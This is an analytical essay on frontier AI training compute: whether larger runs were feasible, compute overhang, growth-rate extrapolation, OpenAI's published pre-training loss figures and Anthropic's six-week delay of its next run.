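### Whether a much larger run was possible

If a large run only works after experiments, a lab that used 10% of its computing on the final run could not have made that run ten times larger by skipping the experiments.

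Considering money alone, OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs in 2024 by cutting the rest of its research computing by about a tenth. If methods improve threefold a year, and this progress shrinks in proportion to the experiments a lab gives up, OpenAI would have ended the year with methods about 11% less efficient but twice the computation in its final runs. This calculation is crude because some experiments matter far more than others, but it suggests that a moderately larger run would have been well worth the lost experiments.

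OpenAI's supply of chips limited the size of a training run more than its budget did. Epoch AI estimates that the company's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, so it had about 200,000 in mid-2024. A cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s was 20% to 50% of that. A run that cost a tenth of the year's research budget therefore took perhaps a third of OpenAI's chips while it lasted, and a run ten times larger was impossible in the same time. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough computing even for the run OpenAI did, so engineers had to train across several.

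A run of 10^27 FLOP, the next step up, was also out of reach. In the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said it would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, which "would be pretty irresponsible". He counted about 500,000 chips at the start of the year. At 35% utilisation, the run would have needed 370,000 H100s for 90 days, nearly OpenAI's whole fleet by Epoch AI's later count.

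GPT-5 is a different case. A run of 5×10^25 FLOP needs about 18,500 H100s for 90 days, or 5% of what OpenAI had at the start of 2025, so OpenAI had enough chips for a run several times larger. But if Epoch AI is right, it did not know how to use them on a larger model by August. A larger GPT-5 would have come out later, or on time with methods that OpenAI had not tested at that scale.

AI researchers say a lab can't skip testing. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, said a lab wants to be sure it has the right methods before it commits computing to a long run. OpenAI's staff said they did "a number of very large de-risking runs" for GPT-4.5, which are trial runs that expose problems before the final one. The project took about two years, according to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the same discussion. Much of the preparation was therefore over before the final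 run began, and an analyst can't count the money already spent on it as part of that run's budget.

xAI came closest to trying the alternative with Grok 4, which was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". One model from a young lab is thin evidence, but it fits the view that a large run without enough experiments is possible and a poor use of the chips.

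Some experiments are unrelated to the next large run, though, and a lab can postpone those. Labs can also move chips between projects quickly. In August 2026, after OpenAI found signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, it restricted the model to more secure systems. Within a week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI soon found other work for at least some of the chips, which suggests that other projects were waiting.

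In 2024, OpenAI could have made its final run at most two or three times larger, and only by stopping much of its other work. In 2025 it had enough chips for a much larger increase, and the obstacle was knowing what to do with them.

OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. If the share going to final runs stayed the same as in 2024, about $3 billion would go to them. That would buy about 1.9×10^27 FLOP, nearly four times the compute used to train Grok 4. The whole budget could buy ten times as much, but the smaller figure is a better estimate of the largest run to expect, though it assumes that the share from one unusual year still applies.

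Labs could replace such guesses with records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they track how much computation goes to pre-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, their own use of AI, and serving customers. It rates this fairly feasible, because labs already plan large runs months ahead and watch their computing costs closely. Deciding which category a job belongs to is the hard part. A de-risking run for GPT-4.5, for instance, was an experiment, but the final run could not have gone ahead safely without it.

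## Whether unused capacity leads to larger runs later

A forecaster can estimate the size of training runs a few years from now by extrapolating either the cost of past runs or the labs' spending on computing, but the two have grown at different rates. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortised cost of frontier runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Josh You of Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $40 billion at an annual rate.

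If the cost of a lab's largest run grows 2.4-fold a year and its budget triples each year, the run's share of the budget falls by a fifth each year and roughly halves in three years. If the budget quadruples each year instead, the share falls to about a fifth of its starting level in three years. In either case, the lab could eventually pay for a run several times larger than the one it carries out, so a sudden jump in run size might be coming.

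The rates cover different periods and costs, though. The 2.4-fold rate covers about eight years and many developers, and counts only the value that chips lost during each run. Anthropic's fourfold rate covers about three years at one company, and includes the cost of serving customers and the premium Anthropic paid for short-notice capacity in 2026, when rents were rising. Part of the gap would have opened even if Anthropic had used its chips exactly as before, because the amortised cost of using the same chips would have fallen as they aged.

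A different estimate of run costs can even reverse the result. Epoch AI's overview of trends has training costs growing 3.5-fold a year:

| Growth in run costs | Growth in the lab's budget | Run's share of the budget after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 3-fold | 0.5 times the original |
| 2.4-fold | 4-fold | 0.2 times |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.6 times |
| 3.5-fold | 4-fold | 0.7 times |

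The gap also shrinks if the forecaster leaves out the computing that serves customers. OpenAI's research computing cost about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, and the company planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. These figures come from different documents and may not cover quite the same things, but they imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The cost of final runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so final runs could keep almost the same share of research computing. A forecaster extending a budget should therefore use the research budget, because the total also rises when a product becomes popular.

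### How far the rates can be extended

In a one-year forecast, the assumed growth rate matters less than the model used as the starting point. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in mid-2024 for about $390 million. Extending that by a year gives $940 million at 2.4-fold growth and $1.2 billion at threefold growth. Grok 4, the most expensive known run of 2025, cost about $490 million, so both forecasts would have been about twice the actual figure. Extrapolating from GPT-4 gave about $310 million, which was too low. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large run for its date, and starting from an unusual run skews the forecast.

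Projections over several years depend heavily on the assumed growth rate, and a rate taken from a boom soon gives absurd results. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year by the autumn of 2029. The payments it has already promised for October 2027 through the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, or three times its current spending. Anthropic will surely sign more contracts, but it would need an extraordinary number to stay on the fourfold path. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extrapolates the labs' hiring in the same way and arrives at 9.4 million Anthropic employees in 2033. OpenAI's own projections for 2025 to 2030, covered in the discussion of the post, show much slower growth than in the past.

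Chip supply is another reason to expect slower growth. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's stock only if the lab takes a larger share of it.

### The compute overhang argument

A compute overhang is computing capacity that a lab has but has not yet put into a larger training run. The argument that an overhang leads to a jump in run size is that the lab keeps adding chips while its largest run stays about the same size, so the run uses a shrinking share of its capacity. When the lab finds a reason to do a large run, it can do one many times the size of the last without waiting for more chips. Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue similarly that chips would pile up during a pause and the first run after it would be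 enormous.

By this measure, OpenAI's overhang was large at the start of 2026. It had about 200,000 H100-equivalents when it trained GPT-4.5 in mid-2024, and 1.74 million by the end of 2025. A new run using the same share of its chips as GPT-4.5, for the same length of time, would have been nearly nine times as large as that run and almost twenty times as large as GPT-5's.

The overhang run would have been much larger than GPT-5, but it would only have brought OpenAI back to the trend, because GPT-5 had fallen so far below it. The computation used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run eighteen months after GPT-4.5 would be expected to be about eleven times as large as GPT-4.5. Extending that trend and ignoring GPT-5 would have given much the same forecast as counting chips.

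The argument is weakest in calling the capacity "unused", because OpenAI was using its chips to serve customers and run experiments in 2025. GPT-5 also suggests that a lab with plenty of chips may not yet know how to use them on a larger model. A large gap between capacity and run size shows that a much larger run is possible, but it is little help in predicting when that run will happen.

A year without a jump also doesn't mean that none is coming. Transformer describes headlines in the autumn of 2024 saying that scaling was dead, after reports that larger pre-training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. The disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 a few months later seemed to support that view, but pre-training then improved faster in 2026 than it had for years.

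### What OpenAI's loss figures show

The evidence for that improvement comes from figures that labs normally keep secret. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

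loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. Once OpenAI had a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, it began to solve open problems in mathematics.

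The improvement was uneven. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

A rough calculation gives the same ratio. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly moved until the end of 2025, an average of 0.027 a year over three years. If the loss was still about 0.9 at the end of 2025 and reached 0.76 by the autumn of 2026, it fell by 0.14 in about nine months, or 0.19 a year, which is seven times as fast.

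The long plateau makes the ratio look more dramatic than it otherwise might. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart, so by release dates the loss fell even faster then than in 2026. The nearly three years when the loss did not fall need explaining as much as the renewed fall does.

Scaling laws, the measured relationships between loss and training computation, make the fall more surprising. Each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computation than the one before, so steady growth in computation should produce a slowdown. METR pointed out that the curve got steeper instead.

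### Four explanations

In a reply to METR's analysis, the LessWrong user gw wrote that the labs had stored up computing capacity and delayed research. In gw's account, pre-training stalled while OpenAI put its effort into reasoning models, but chips and untested ideas kept accumulating. When OpenAI returned to pre-training, it used several years' worth of them at once. If so, the rapid fall in loss should slow to a more ordinary pace when the backlog runs out.

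OpenAI's explanation is similar. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and to a lesser extent to automation. In both explanations, the gains of 2026 come from earlier investment. They differ on what comes next, because a backlog can be used only once, while a company that keeps investing can expect more results as later projects mature. Pachocki expects a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 before long, but that forecast extends the recent trend and is consistent with several explanations.

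The third candidate is that AI systems are helping researchers to improve AI. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in a separate study of Anthropic, estimated that capabilities there had recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's help with research was probably responsible for most of the increase. If the same thing is happening to pre-training at OpenAI, better models will help to design still better ones, and the loss should fall faster each year until a bottleneck prevents it. METR observed no such bottlenecks, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

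AI help can't explain how the fall in loss began. Loss started to fall with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and OpenAI must have settled much of that model's design in 2025. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed only 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026, and 46% in October. Even in October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Pachocki does say that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, so AI help may explain the latest part of the fall. It may also matter more in 2027, when he thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training is conceivable.

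OpenAI's account is also somewhat more credible because Pachocki's essay argued for industry-wide limits on development, and a larger role for automation would have strengthened his case.

Finally, part of the acceleration may be an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. The most obvious possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, roughly doubling the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good.

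If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96, and there would have been a real improvement of 0.05 during the apparent plateau that followed. Adding this to the earlier fall would raise the average for 2022 to 2025 from 0.027 to 0.043 a year and reduce the sevenfold acceleration to a little over fourfold. A tokenizer change in 2024 would not affect the fall in 2026.

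The test text could distort the 2026 figures as well. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code, or on newer code similar to the snapshot, those models would predict the snapshot better without having improved as much on other text. OpenAI also admits that the held-out dataset is small. Pachocki warns that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of what they were trained on.

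Microsoft provides a partial check. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, compared this to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's private code as much as OpenAI could have, so a model can get well below GPT-4's 0.91 without that advantage. But MAI-2 Base's loss was still above 0.76, and the comparison doesn't rule out that both companies trained on more code in general.

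### What would separate the explanations

OpenAI published the losses but not the computation used for each run, which is the figure forecasters most need. If the 2026 models used ten times as much computation as GPT-5, larger runs explain much of the fall in losses, as we would expect from the overhang argument. If they used about the same amount, better methods or data explain it, and OpenAI may still have most of its overhang.

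| Explanation | What should happen next | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored-up chips and delayed research | A burst, then a return to a slower fall | Run sizes jumped in 2026, and many of the design changes date from 2024 and 2025 |
| Long-term investment | The loss keeps falling while investment grows | Gains follow research spending by a fairly constant delay |
| AI help with research | The fall gets steeper | Loss drops at a fixed number of FLOP, and staff trace more of the design changes to AI |
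| Measurement | The fall is smaller on other text | Loss per byte improves more slowly on several independent test sets |

Loss per byte avoids the tokenizer problem because a byte of text is the same size for every model. OpenAI could also run an old training recipe at the size of a 2026 run. The resulting drop in loss would be the effect of computation, and the rest of the 2026 run's improvement would be the effect of methods and data.

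Other labs' figures would help too, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. He argued that at first the change from model to model within one company matters more than comparisons between companies. If the loss at every large lab stalled in 2023 and fell sharply in 2026, a shared cause, such as better chips, would be more likely. If it fell steadily elsewhere, OpenAI's own decisions probably caused its plateau.

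For now, the first two explanations have the most support. Measurement problems might account for part of the sevenfold figure but hardly all of it, and AI help came too late to have started the fall. That makes 2026 a weak guide to the size of future runs. The loss shows that OpenAI's pre-training got much better, but a forecaster who converts that improvement into FLOP has to guess how much of it came from bigger runs.

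The loss and capability figures also measure different things. METR found that progress sped up twofold in capabilities at Anthropic and sevenfold in loss at OpenAI. Capabilities improved quickly through 2024 and 2025 because of reasoning models, whose gains pre-training loss doesn't capture, so capabilities had less room to speed up.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to train models below a certain loss until they have, for instance, better ways to monitor what their models do. Unlike a threshold in dollars or FLOP, this limit would not need updating when chips got cheaper or methods improved, although labs would have to agree on which text to use to measure loss. It would also create a gap between what labs could train and what they did train that forecasts of budgets or chips would not predict.

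### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic has already created a small gap of this kind on its own. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (the work of making a model act as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

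Anthropic had about $132 billion in its accounts, so it could afford the run. If it had planned to use a fifth of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025, six weeks of the run would have taken about 240 million chip-hours, or $480 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most of those chips probably did not sit idle, because Anthropic was short of capacity for its customers and could use them for experiments.

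A record of actual spending would show only a longer interval between two large runs. A chip shortage, a failed experiment or a change of plan would produce the same interval. Outsiders know the reason here because Amodei announced it, and labs are not generally required to announce such reasons.

The delay may make the eventual run larger. If Anthropic's computing power is growing fourfold a year, it will have about 17% more after six weeks, and the same share of its chips would support a run that much bigger. If its methods improve threefold a year, they would add about 14% in efficiency. This is the overhang argument on a small scale. A one-year pause at the same rates would leave the lab with four times the chips, but only if it kept buying them, and a lab that expected a long pause would probably buy fewer.

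The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the length of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

An effect this small is plausible because Anthropic postponed one input to progress and left most of the others unchanged. Its researchers can keep improving methods and testing them at small scale, and its suppliers keep delivering chips, so the later run starts from a better position. Other labs also kept working. As an illustration, assume the six-week delay sets Anthropic back by one week overall, and Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of being the first to develop the dangerous capabilities. Those capabilities would then arrive a little over two days later on average, or less if a rival was close behind.

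Lifland calls Amodei's post a step in the right direction but has serious disagreements with it. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the United States' lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The project would pause all AI research and development as soon as possible, including the work on methods that continues during Anthropic's delay. Postponing a single pre-training run, by contrast, mostly moves computing to other uses.
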